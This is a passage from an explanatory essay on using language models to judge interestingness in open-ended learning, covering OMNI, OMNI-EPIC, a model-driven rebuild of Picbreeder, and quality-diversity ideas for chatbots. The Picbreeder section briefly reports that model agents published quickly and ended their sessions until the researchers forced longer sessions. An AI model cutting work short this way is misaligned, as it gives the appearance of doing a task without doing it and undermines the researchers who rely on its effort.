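Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Lehman and Stanley, propose in *OMNI* using a language model to judge what is interesting. They agree with much of the criticism of novelty measures, and write that handmade formulas for this "consistently fall short" because a program can score well with many trivial variations. A household robot, for instance, could keep rearranging the silverware forever.

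Their system chooses practice tasks for an AI agent learning to play a simplified version of Minecraft. It is more likely to select tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed, since the agent is probably learning from them. It also prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well to predict which others would be interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001 before rescaling all the chances.

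Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a slightly different number of logs, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the agent were learning equally fast from the interesting and boring tasks and not at all from the difficult ones, the interesting tasks would get 14% of the practice without the language model and over 99% if the model's answers were all correct. The team reports that its method beat both random choice and selection by learning progress alone. However, the researchers had decided beforehand that numerical variations were boring, and recognizing a repeated task is easier than judging which new one is worth learning.

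*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method by using a model to write new tasks as code. It then uses a model to classify whether each new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in an archive. This is close to novelty search, with the model's classification in place of the average distance.

Two papers question whether to rely on the model's judgments. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that such systems don't compare the model's choices with what people select. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) accepts that the method has worked in practice, but argues that what a person would want to learn next may not be what helps an artificial learner improve.

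### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues tested a model's taste more directly by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its users with models that can interpret images. Ten agents worked in parallel, choosing parents from 15 images at a time and publishing to a shared archive. At first the agents could publish at any time, but they published quickly and ended their sessions, so the team made every session last 20 generations.

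The team measured how well the archives covered 1,824 common objects and how varied the images were in appearance and meaning. Higher numbers are better.

| Who chooses | Common objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

By these measures, the standard model's choices produced hardly more variety than chance. Giving the agents different personalities increased variety, but it also spread nondescript and noisy images through the archive. So the higher scores may partly reflect the trivial novelty that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

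Earle and colleagues judge the human archive to be more diverse and evocative, with bolder steps from one published image to the next. This judgment is partly impressionistic, but it suggests that a general-purpose model can't yet replace Picbreeder's users. All three scores rose slightly when a quarter of the actions were random.

### Variety in conversation

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites to toxic language, and *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies coevolution to models and their tasks. Toxicity is a much narrower quality than conversational skill, and a task can have its own test of success.

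MAP-Elites could sort chatbots into a grid by the length of their replies and how often they ask questions, both of which a computer can count. A quiet listener and a talkative adviser would then both survive, which is useful because the friend with the estranged sister may want either. But MAP-Elites would still need a fitness function to choose between two quiet listeners.

If nobody could supply that measure, the program could keep the first chatbot to reach each cell. Five ranges for each feature would give 25 chatbots, and a person could talk to each for ten minutes in a little over four hours. The person would have 25 styles to choose from, but no reason to expect any of the chatbots to be good.
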